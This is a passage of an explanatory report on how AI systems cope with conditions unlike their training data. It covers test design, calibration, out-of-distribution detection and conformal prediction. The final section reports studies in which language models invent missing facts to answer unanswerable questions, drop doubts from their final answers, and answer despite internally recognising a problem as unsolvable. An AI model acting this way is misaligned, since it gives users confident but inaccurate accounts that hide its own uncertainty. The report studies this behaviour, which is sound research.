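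The observer can then repeat the questions with another change added, such as a medicine that suppresses coughing. An agent with zero regret will still switch at 0.375, because the illness causes the cough and not the reverse. If the added change is a vaccine that prevents the illness, the agent will switch later. By repeating this for each variable, the observer recovers the direction and strength of every causal link.

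Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. An agent with small regret must have an approximately correct model, and the possible error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for each of these shifts.

The result depends on several assumptions.

- The agent's decision does not itself change the part of the world that determines the pay-off. This fits a diagnosis but not a robot moving through a room.
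- The shifts matter, in the sense that different conditions call for different decisions.
- The agent has low regret for interventions on every variable that affects the pay-off, including variables it cannot observe.
- The world is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, in which some variable has no effect on the average pay-off.

The third assumption is by far the most demanding. The theorem does not imply that a classifier that works at five hospitals has a full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would require only part of one. The agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that its decisions contain the same information as one, but the proof does not show that the model exists in any recognisable form inside the network.

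The theorem explains why some of the failures described earlier are unavoidable. Data from one setting can show that illness and coughing go together without showing which causes the other. A system that has only such data is not guaranteed to adapt correctly both when the illness becomes more common and when something else makes people cough. No training method can supply the direction of causation, which has to come from experiments, from data collected under different conditions, or from people who know the subject.

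Later work has extended the argument to sequences of decisions, in which actions do affect the world. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes this extension and notes that this line of work relies on telling the agent which task or setting it is in. *General agents contain world models* (2025) combines the theorem with a similar one about agents that pursue many goals in a fixed environment, and concludes that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

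Developers may not need to build causal structure into a model, because the model might learn it from suitable data. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models that received the correct diagram of causes with models that did not. The diagram made no difference to errors in new conditions when both had the same data and could observe everything relevant, but it helped when part of the situation was hidden.

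## How is a system tested across environments before it is deployed?

Before deploying a system, developers can test it on data from sites, time periods and equipment that were not used in building it. No training method guarantees good performance on new data, so buyers have to rely largely on these tests. How useful the tests are depends heavily on how the developers choose the test data.

### A test plan for the pneumonia classifier

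Suppose the invented company wants to sell its pneumonia classifier to hospitals across the country. It first narrows the operating domain in its manual from "frontal chest X-rays of adults" to something like "frontal chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or over, from fixed or portable digital machines, in hospitals with an emergency department".

Next, the company lists what varies within that domain, such as the make and type of machine, the patient's age and the season. Four makes, two types of machine, three age bands and two seasons give 48 combinations, too many to collect enough cases for each. The company can test each factor separately and add the few combinations that doctors expect to be common or dangerous, such as elderly patients on portable machines in winter.

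The company then sets aside whole hospitals for testing, because a random split would leave shortcuts undetected. It can also train on images up to 2024 and test on images from 2025, or leave one make of machine out of training and test on images from that make. If the developers adjust the model to improve a poor result at a held-out hospital, that hospital has become part of development, and the final test needs a different one.

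The company sets its pass marks before it sees any results, including a minimum for the worst group, such as 85% sensitivity. If the classifier catches 90 of 100 cases in a group, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the true figure could be 84%, below the minimum. If it catches 180 of 200, the margin is about 4 points, and the group passes. Small groups can also look bad by chance. If the true sensitivity is 90% in each of 20 groups of 100 cases, the lowest score will typically be about 84%. Using a short list of groups with plenty of cases in each avoids this, but the list may omit a group that matters.

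The last step before use is a silent trial. The software runs on live images at the new hospital, but staff do not see its scores and treat patients as usual. This exposes faults that an archive would hide, such as files that arrive late or lack the patient's age. The hidden scores also cannot affect treatment, so the feedback loops described earlier do not distort the results. Doctors have to confirm the diagnosis for a sample of the patients the classifier did not flag, or its missed cases will go uncounted. The fourth hospital sees about 400 pneumonia cases a year on its portable machine, so a trial there would take about six months to collect 200 of them.

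Staff do not see the system's scores during a silent trial, so the trial cannot show how they will respond to them. Radiologists might, for example, start to read unflagged images less carefully. Developers can also test driving software by having it plan each manoeuvre while a person drives. But if the software would have braked and the person did not, the rest of the recording does not show what would have happened if the car had braked.

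### What a random split misses

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, measured how much the choice of held-out data matters for models that predict where road users will move next. They split about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes in four ways and trained five models from scratch on each split.

| Held-out scenes | Change in error of final position | Change in rate of predicted collisions |
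|---|---|---|
| Random 15% | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| 15% with the most irrelevant road users, whom the test then removes | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| 15% most relevant to safety | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The figures compare held-out scenes with familiar ones, averaged over the five models. A developer who used only the random split would have seen almost no loss in performance. The choice of measure also matters, because the safety-relevant scenes increased position error the least of the three deliberate splits but were the only ones to increase collisions.

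As with the wheat fields, the new scenes may be harder for any model, but the results for the road layouts suggest that unfamiliarity raised the errors. The held-out layouts were mostly long, straight roads. The simplest model, which ignores the map and all other road users, had a 4.5% smaller position error on them, while the four models that use the map had errors 8% to 37% larger.

A model whose error rises by only a small percentage can also be inaccurate. On the safety-relevant scenes, the simplest model's position error rose by only 3%, from 11.0 to 11.3 metres. The error of Wayformer, the most accurate model by this measure, rose by 11%, but only from 2.1 to 2.4 metres. Navarro and colleagues therefore give each model two scores. "Quality" compares its errors with those of the simplest model, and "stability" compares them with its own errors under the random split. The ranking by quality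 was almost the reverse of the ranking by stability.

The stability score can be misleading because it combines results on familiar and held-out scenes, and taking the dangerous scenes out of training also makes the familiar set easier. Wayformer scored 1.03 on the safety split, nominally better than with no shift, although it did worse on the held-out scenes than on the familiar ones by all five error measures. A buyer would learn more from seeing the errors on the two sets separately. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per split, so some of the smaller differences may be due to random variation in training.

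### How many trials without a failure are enough?

Some failures are so serious that a developer hopes to see none in testing. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05. The true rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 trials without a failure, and 0.1% after 3,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the approximation for samples larger than 30.

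*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

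Even a fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles and have a 78% chance of at least one. A comparison that allows for some deaths requires far more driving. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, for an 80% chance of demonstrating that it was safer. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not determine by test driving before release whether a fleet was safer, and recommended simulation and pilot schemes as supplements.

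Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 183 instead of 1,024. It also reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, instead of 58. Differences this large take far fewer miles to establish than a difference of 20%. But these miles were driven after release, so they do not refute Kalra and Paddock's point about testing before release. The formula also assumes a fixed failure rate, so a developer that updates its software needs a reason to think that miles driven by the old version are still evidence about the new one.

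### Why the number of environments matters

The calculation requires independent trials, and 100,000 X-rays from one hospital are only one trial of how the classifier performs at a new hospital. If the company tests it at ten randomly chosen hospitals and it passes at all ten, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26%, so it could still fail at about a quarter of such hospitals. Testing more patients at the same ten hospitals would make each pass more certain but would not lower this limit. To bring the limit below 5%, the classifier would have to pass at 59 hospitals in a row.

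Even these limits are valid only if the hospitals were chosen at random. Hospitals that volunteer for a trial may well have newer machines and better records than the rest, and the result would then apply only to hospitals like them.

The number of hospitals also affects how well a test measures average performance. Suppose the classifier's true sensitivity averages 90% but varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

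| Test design | Pneumonia cases | Margin of error for the average hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hospitals, 400 cases each | 1,200 | ±7.0 points |
| 3 hospitals, 4,000 cases each | 12,000 | ±6.8 points |
| 12 hospitals, 100 cases each | 1,200 | ±3.8 points |

Collecting ten times as many cases from the same three hospitals barely reduces the margin, whereas spreading the original 1,200 cases over 12 hospitals almost halves it. But 100 cases per hospital are too few to say much about any one hospital.

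### Graded stress tests

Real test data contain few examples of the worst conditions, so developers also create them. In a graded stress test, they increase one disturbance step by step and record where the system begins to fail. *CNS-Bench* tests more than 40 image classifiers this way, using an image generator to redraw pictures with more and more of a single change, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style. The set covers 14 kinds of change in about 192,000 images. A picture's failure point is the lowest severity at which the classifier gets the object wrong.

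The failure points show differences that an average would hide. As snow increased, the number of pictures the classifiers failed on rose gradually. With the cartoon style, most failures came suddenly at about the same severity, perhaps because "comic book" is one of the categories and the classifiers began to choose it. The ranking of the classifiers could also change with severity. With the painting style, one widely used type of network did better than its rivals at low severity and worse at high. A user who knows how bad conditions will get should therefore compare classifiers at that severity.

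The image generator can distort an object until it is unrecognisable. The makers built a filter to remove such pictures, but in a check on the filtered set, about 1% still did not show the right object. When adding snow, the generator can also change other parts of the picture because of associations in its training data. Its severity scale has no physical unit, so a car maker cannot convert "snow level 2" into metres of visibility.

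A comparison with real photographs suggests that the stress test may be too lenient. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object stayed at about 95% accuracy on generated pictures of up to moderately bad weather, but scored lower on real photographs of bad weather. The test's makers attribute part of the gap to other differences in those photographs, such as image quality and size, but a system in use will meet such differences too.

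### Simulation, and changes in the middle of a task

Simulation extends stress testing to systems that take actions. A developer can, for example, stage a thousand near-collisions without endangering anyone and replay each one with a single factor changed.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests robot policies, the models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, on simulated tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. It was built because high scores on an earlier version seemed to mean little. Some robots carried out the same grasp after the target object had been removed, or made nearly the same movements when the instruction was meaningless. The new test includes 22 kinds of change made before the task starts and 20 that happen while the robot is working, such as an object moving or a camera failing. People reviewed all 1,648 altered tasks six times to check that they were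 still possible.

All 17 policies did worse under both kinds of change. Success fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points when the change came during the task. The policies' ranking can also change, as four of the stronger ones show.

| Policy | No change | Change before the task | Change during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
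| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |

The last two columns cover different sets of changes, so they do not show that changes during a task are easier. Comparing the same kind of change made before and during a task is more informative. LingBot-VA succeeded 57% of the time when an object's destination was different from the start, but only 29% when the destination moved during the task. With a change to the camera, it succeeded 6% of the time when the change was present from the start and 61% when it happened during the task. A developer therefore cannot infer one result from the other. Pausing after a disturbance, one possible remedy, raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies tested and lowered it by 16 points for the fifth.

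Combined changes caused the worst results. π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time with one change made before the task and 92.5% with another. If the two changes caused failures independently, it should have succeeded about 65% of the time with both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time, and four other policies scored between 9% and 13%. These figures call for caution because a policy that always succeeded at one of the eight test tasks and always failed at the other seven would also score 12.5%. The changes may have exposed a weakness that all five policies share, or together they may have made most of the tasks impossible. Having a person attempt the same tasks by remote control would help distinguish between these explanations.

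*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also provides 39,390 training examples that apply the same kinds of change to other tasks. After training on a small set of such examples, π0.5 succeeded 96% of the time when something blocked its path, up from 20%, but only 21% of the time when the camera had shifted. Once developers train on these examples, a high score will show that a robot copes with the kinds of change in the benchmark, but it will be weaker evidence that the robot copes with others.

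Navarro and colleagues note that a model may do badly in simulation because the simulated road users move implausibly. Running some of the same situations on a test track helps to check this. Estimating a crash rate from simulated crashes also requires data from real roads. If a car crashes in 2% of simulated cut-ins, its crash rate per mile depends on how often other drivers actually cut in.

### Formal verification

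A test checks a finite number of inputs, while formal verification proves a statement about every input in a defined set by calculating limits on the network's outputs.

For example, a tiny network takes as input the brightness b of an image, which is between 0.4 and 0.6, and flags the image if its score is above 0.75.

score = max(0, 2b − 0.5) + max(0, 1 − b)

Over this range the first term is at least 0.3 and the second at least 0.4, so the score is at least 0.7, which is too low to prove that the network always flags the image. But the two minimums occur at opposite ends of the range, so the score never actually falls to 0.7. The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the range in half. From 0.4 to 0.5 the terms are at least 0.3 and 0.5, and from 0.5 to 0.6 they are at least 0.5 and 0.4. The score is therefore at least 0.8 everywhere, which proves that the network flags the image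 for all of the infinitely many values of b in the range.

A real X-ray has millions of pixels, and the number of pieces to check can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so full proofs are most practical for small networks with few inputs, such as simple controllers. Specifying what to prove is harder still. The set of all images up to 20% darker than a given X-ray is precisely defined, but nobody can define the set of all portable X-rays that show pneumonia. A proof about brightness would not cover the other ways an X-ray changes when the patient cannot sit up.

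Verification can still help choose between models when nobody can write down the right answers. The study of 16 network-control agents mentioned earlier used a verifier to search for inputs on which independently trained agents disagreed most, and discarded the agents that disagreed most with the others. The method works if good agents tend to agree and bad ones fail in different ways, so it would not catch a shortcut that all of them had learned.

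### General-purpose models

A test plan starts from an operating domain, but a general-purpose language model barely has one. The same model may draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions, and nobody can draw a random sample of its future uses. In 2026, developers test such models on large collections of narrower tasks, including questions kept private and long assignments in simulated workplaces, and experts try to provoke failures. Developers often release a model to a limited group first.

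Testers can also replay past requests through the new model. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no serious failure, the upper limit on the serious failure rate is about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. For a service with ten million requests a day, that still allows 10,000 serious failures daily. The sample also reflects what people asked of the previous model, and a more capable model will attract new uses.

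An organisation that uses the model for one job can define a domain for that job and test within it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify written reports of crashes involving automated cars. The operators had also filled in fixed fields, which the model did not see, so Jang could check its answers against them. It was right 99.6% of the time about whether a crash happened on a public road, but only 74% of the time about the type of crash. It was right 87% of the time about which vehicle had struck the other, but in only 7 of the 26 cases where the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, a weakness that a pass mark for the average alone would have hidden. Jang suspects that the model followed the wording of the operators, who write the reports.

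Jang also had the model judge whether a crash was serious enough to report to the police, then edited the reports in ways that should have a known effect on its rating. This method, called metamorphic testing, doesn't require a correct answer for the original report. Adding a sign of seriousness, such as an injury or a police visit, correctly raised the rating in 94% to 100% of cases. Irrelevant edits, such as a different company name, should have had no effect but changed the rating in about 18% of cases.

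### Are the tested conditions part of the claim?

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that any claim about a system's performance must include the conditions in which it was measured. Their main example is the crash reports that American regulators require from operators of automated cars. The reports are meant to reveal incidents, but people also use them to compare companies, even though a company that drives more miles can have more crashes with safer cars. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which an evaluator states, before comparing systems, which ability is being tested, how many chances there were to fail, in what conditions, how the events were recorded and who controlled the data.

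They present no data of their own, but much of Jang's study of the same crash reports supports their argument. When Jang counted a crash as severe if either vehicle needed towing, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. But operators also tow automated cars that have little damage but cannot resume driving by themselves. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crash met any of the criteria for severity. Comparing injuries raised a similar problem. Someone was hurt in 28% of the automated cars' more serious crashes and 66% of the human drivers', but about two-fifths of that gap disappeared when Jang left out automated cars that were travelling empty.

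The study also shows that compliance data can support a comparison if the claim is narrow enough. Jang had no mileage for most operators, so the study compares the mix of crashes rather than their frequency. Under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was at most 56% as large. Waymo's mileage-based figures fit this pattern, with falls of 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 97% for single-vehicle ones, against 82% overall. They only partly confirm Jang's result, because most of the driverless crashes in the sample were Waymo's.

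Lin and colleagues do not settle how far a claim may extend beyond the tested conditions. Strictly, results from five cities would apply only to those five, but people in a sixth want to know what to expect. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was between 0.5 and 0.9 per million miles in each of its five reported areas, while the human rate ranged from 2.0 to 6.7. This is encouraging for a similar sixth city, but even if Waymo had chosen the five at random, the service might still do worse than people in up to 45% of cities. Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta also all have mild winters, so a claim about Minneapolis would need separate evidence from driving in snow.

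## Can a system tell when it is outside the conditions it was built for?

A system can sometimes detect that an input is unlike its training data, but no method does this reliably, and the differences detected may be harmless. Tests before deployment support claims only about the conditions tested, so operators need another way to notice when the system is outside those conditions. The easiest warning sign to obtain is the model's confidence.

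### Confidence and calibration

A classifier usually computes a raw score z for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The highest of these probabilities is the model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers with 80% confidence are correct.

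The most common measure of the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy is the expected calibration error. Answers are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with an average confidence of 95%, of which 90% are right, and 400 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 68% are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 percentage points. A low error does not make a model useful. If 10% of X-rayed patients have pneumonia, a program that gives every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish patients who have pneumonia from those who don't.

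Developers often correct overconfidence after training with temperature scaling, which divides all the model's raw scores by one number, T. With scores of 4 and 1, the model is 95% confident in the first answer. With T = 2, the scores become 2 and 0.5, and its confidence falls to 82%, but its answer stays the same. Developers choose T using held-out data from the old distribution, so it may not suit new data.

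In 2019, AI systems often did not detect when they were outside the conditions they were built for. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on 80 altered versions of the test images, made by applying 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five strengths.

| Method | Median calibration error | Error on the worst quarter of versions |
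|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 points | 28.8 or more |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 points | 18.0 or more |
| Averaging ten networks | 3.7 points | 11.0 or more |

Temperature scaling gave slightly worse calibration than no correction on ad-click data in which the researchers had replaced some of the inputs at random.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image models tend to be underconfident, rather than overconfident, on familiar pictures. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time, but its calibration error was 9.4 points. Under shift, accuracy usually falls more than confidence does, so an underconfident model becomes better calibrated. On Recht and colleagues' re-creation of ImageNet, the newer models' calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

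This improvement comes from two errors that partly cancel, so it does not show that the newer models recognise unfamiliar pictures. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand, using temperature scaling, can remove the benefit. For one recent model, this correction increased the calibration error by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of damage and by 3.4 points at the highest. The pattern also did not hold for four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, another design, whether the models were old or new.

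In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied 420 models across eight tasks under real shifts, such as new scanners and new countries. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and averaging several fine-tuned models worked best. For a single model, adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the data used to correct its calibration helped. But better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on familiar data.

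### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If someone sends an X-ray of a knee to the pneumonia classifier, the model still has to divide 100% between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". An out-of-distribution detector is meant to catch such an image. It gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Most detectors base the score on the model's confidence, distances between features, or the likelihood of the input.

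Detectors based on confidence flag an input as foreign when the model is unsure about it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that a model can be sure about a foreign input and unsure about a familiar one. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats. An ordinary photograph of two objects often gets low confidence because two labels are correct. Across 14 image models, confidence detectors that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones on average.

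Other detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the input's features, μ is the average for the nearest class, and Σ describes how the features vary in the training data. With a single feature, D is simply the number of standard deviations from the average. The weakness is that a network learns only the features its task requires. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. It had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

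A foreign object can be harder to detect because it looks less like what the model was trained to examine. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors, mainly on photographs of skin lesions that contained ink marks or colour charts. Most detectors did worse when the marks differed in colour from a lesion. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Recolouring the charts on the same photographs had a similar effect, so differences between the photographs do not explain the result.

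The effect also appeared in chest X-rays. When a model was trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright, the detector found small bright squares better than dark ones. When Anthony and colleagues darkened the hearts in the training images, it became better at finding dark squares. Their explanation is that colour already varies a lot in the training features, and distances like Mahalanobis discount differences in directions of high variation. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap. Missing the ink marks mattered because black ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 9 points and purple ink by 20.

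A detector could use a generative model to estimate each input's probability density under the training distribution, then flag inputs with a low density. This seems more direct, but it can miss unusual inputs because the inputs with the highest density need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but in practice nobody will ever see it, because there are so many more sequences with about 600 heads. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes this problem in image models and adds that likelihood is strongly correlated with how simple an image is. A blank X-ray may therefore get a higher likelihood than a real one.

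Li and colleagues add that even a perfect density estimate would not be enough, because detection also depends on how likely the input is under the foreign distribution. Suppose familiar values cluster around 0 and foreign ones around 2. A perfect model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same density, although −2 is almost certainly familiar.

Training with foreign examples helps mainly when the developer can guess what kinds of foreign input the system will meet. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then correctly placed bottles and cans in that category, but not hamsters and mice. In another experiment, training a classifier to give low confidence to a large set of foreign pictures lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar objects, which it should still have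 recognised.

In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) report that a detector that leads on one benchmark often does badly on another. They combine a confidence score with a score from the part of the features that the classifier ignores. Earlier combinations of confidence and features did not consistently beat the separate scores in Li and colleagues' tests. A buyer would therefore need to test any detector on the kinds of unfamiliar input the system is likely to receive.

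A foreign input also does not always lead to an error. The classifier still caught 71% of pneumonia cases on the portable machine, so rejecting all the portable images would have discarded many correct results. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect foreign inputs were generally weaker at predicting a model's mistakes.

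### Why most alarms can be false

If foreign inputs are rare, most of a good detector's alarms are false, just as most positive results were at the second clinic. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is foreign, and the detector raises an alarm for 95% of foreign inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 95 of the 100 foreign ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones cause an alarm, so about 98% of the alarms are false.

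| Foreign inputs | Foreign inputs caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 5% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 5% | 32% |

The second row is close to what Li and colleagues measured, since a detector that accepts 95% of familiar pictures has a false-alarm rate of 5%. A detector can have this problem even with a high AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on how rare foreign inputs are.

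The fourth hospital takes 8,000 chest X-rays a year. At the rates in the first row, its staff would get about eight alarms a week, but only one real alarm every seven weeks. People who have checked 50 false alarms in a row may well stop checking carefully. The response to each alarm therefore has to take little effort, such as asking a radiologist to look at the image sooner. Stopping a self-driving car on a motorway for every alarm would probably cause more harm than it prevented.

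Operators can make alarms more informative by counting them. The hospital takes about 22 images a day and would expect one of them to set off a false alarm. If nine set off the alarm in one day, chance is very unlikely to be the reason, and someone should check whether a machine or its software has changed. If the file records the patient's age or the type of machine, software can also check these against the manual with almost no false alarms, although this would not detect an ink mark.

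An operator can also choose the false-alarm rate. For example, the operator can score 1,000 held-out familiar inputs and raise an alarm only when a new score is more extreme than 990 of them, which keeps the rate at about 1%. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) considers this approach for systems that find objects in pictures, where each object gets its own score. A low rate per object can still produce a high rate per picture. With 20 objects in view and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, 64% of pictures would contain at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent. These systems' confidence scores also depend on an object's size and position, so a single threshold may be too strict for some objects and too lax for others.

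### Answering only when confident

Under selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the rest to a person or another system. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors among the answers but lower coverage, as in this invented example of a skin classifier before and after a clinic changes its camera.

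| Threshold | Answered, old camera | Wrong | Answered, new camera | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 1,000 | 250 (25%) |
| 80% | 800 | 40 (5%) | 700 | 126 (18%) |
| 95% | 500 | 10 (2%) | 450 | 54 (12%) |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a referral to a doctor. If it is 20 times worse, the system should answer only when its chance of error is below 1 in 20, so the threshold is 95%. This calculation assumes that confidence equals the true chance of being right. With the old camera, answers above 95% were wrong 2% of the time, as expected. With the new camera, they were wrong 12% of the time, but coverage fell only from 50% to 45%, so a clinic that monitored coverage alone would have had little warning.

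Ovadia and colleagues found a severe case of this with classifiers of bacterial DNA. The classifiers were trained on ten kinds of bacteria, but the test also included sequences from 60 others. Even among answers with at least 90% confidence, the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any classifier:

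1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each example a score that is high when the model did badly on it, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, work out the score that each possible answer would have if it were correct, and keep every answer whose score is at most q.

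With 99 examples, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.7, the set includes every answer the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives an X-ray a 55% probability of pneumonia, 35% of heart failure and 10% of neither, the set is "pneumonia or heart failure".

The guarantee follows from counting. The new input's true score and the 99 old ones make 100 scores. If the new case is no different in kind from the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model will produce large sets.

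This argument requires the old and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this requirement, but a shift between the old and new examples breaks it. The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs. Suppose 5% of patients are on portable machines and the rest are on fixed ones. If the sets contain the right answer for 52% of patients on portable machines and 92% of those on fixed machines, the overall rate is still 90%.

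Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how well conformal prediction's coverage guarantee held during the COVID-19 pandemic, using business records from a supply chain with eight things to predict about each order. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, set the conformal threshold with half of the records from February to July 2020, and tested on later ones, repeating this 50 times. The target coverage, meaning the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, was 90%.

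| Prediction | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage afterwards | Importance of the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54% |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% | 51% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 49% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 43% |

On the other three tasks, coverage fell to between 81% and 87%. In the three worst cases, the sets shrank as coverage fell sharply, so the models were wrong with high confidence and nobody could have spotted the problem from set size.

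Two of these three models relied mainly on a transaction number, and only about 2% of its values appeared in both the training and the test data. The new numbers probably don't fully explain the loss of coverage, because the same procedure lost far less on records from 2018 and 2019. Lee proposes checking before deployment how much a model depends on its most important feature. Across the eight tasks, this dependence had a correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. The correlation was 0.85 when Lee added eight datasets from other fields, but four of those contained no real shift that could reduce coverage. The sales office model also exceeded the 40% dependence that Lee suggests as a danger mark, yet it lost no coverage. The check worked for one family of models, built from many small decision trees in sequence, and much less well for neural networks.

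An adaptive version of conformal prediction changes the threshold as correct answers arrive. It restored much of the lost coverage, but its sets for predicting the sales group grew to include between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible answers, which makes them of little use for processing an order.

### Do language models decline questions they cannot answer?

A language model can in principle decline to answer, by replying that it does not know or by requesting a missing fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. One is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the prescribed dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, or concern events after the model's training or things nobody knows.

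The models were nearly perfect on one set of unknown facts but almost never correctly refused to answer a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made two models decline 24% less often, on average, than the versions they came from. This happened even in mathematics, where the training had improved their answers. Sometimes a model invented a number missing from the problem and used it to reach a solution. Its written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out.

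A possible cause is that this training rewards correct final answers, which does little to teach a model that some questions have no answer. Instructions describing when to decline improved the results without making the models refuse many more answerable questions. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores do not measure how the much stronger models of late 2026 behave.

Later work suggests that the information is often present inside the model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a simple classifier to detect this signal in a model's internal activity and decide whether the model should answer or ask a question. In conversations with missing information, this method performed nearly as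 well as a system that was told which requests were incomplete. It needs access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models do not have.

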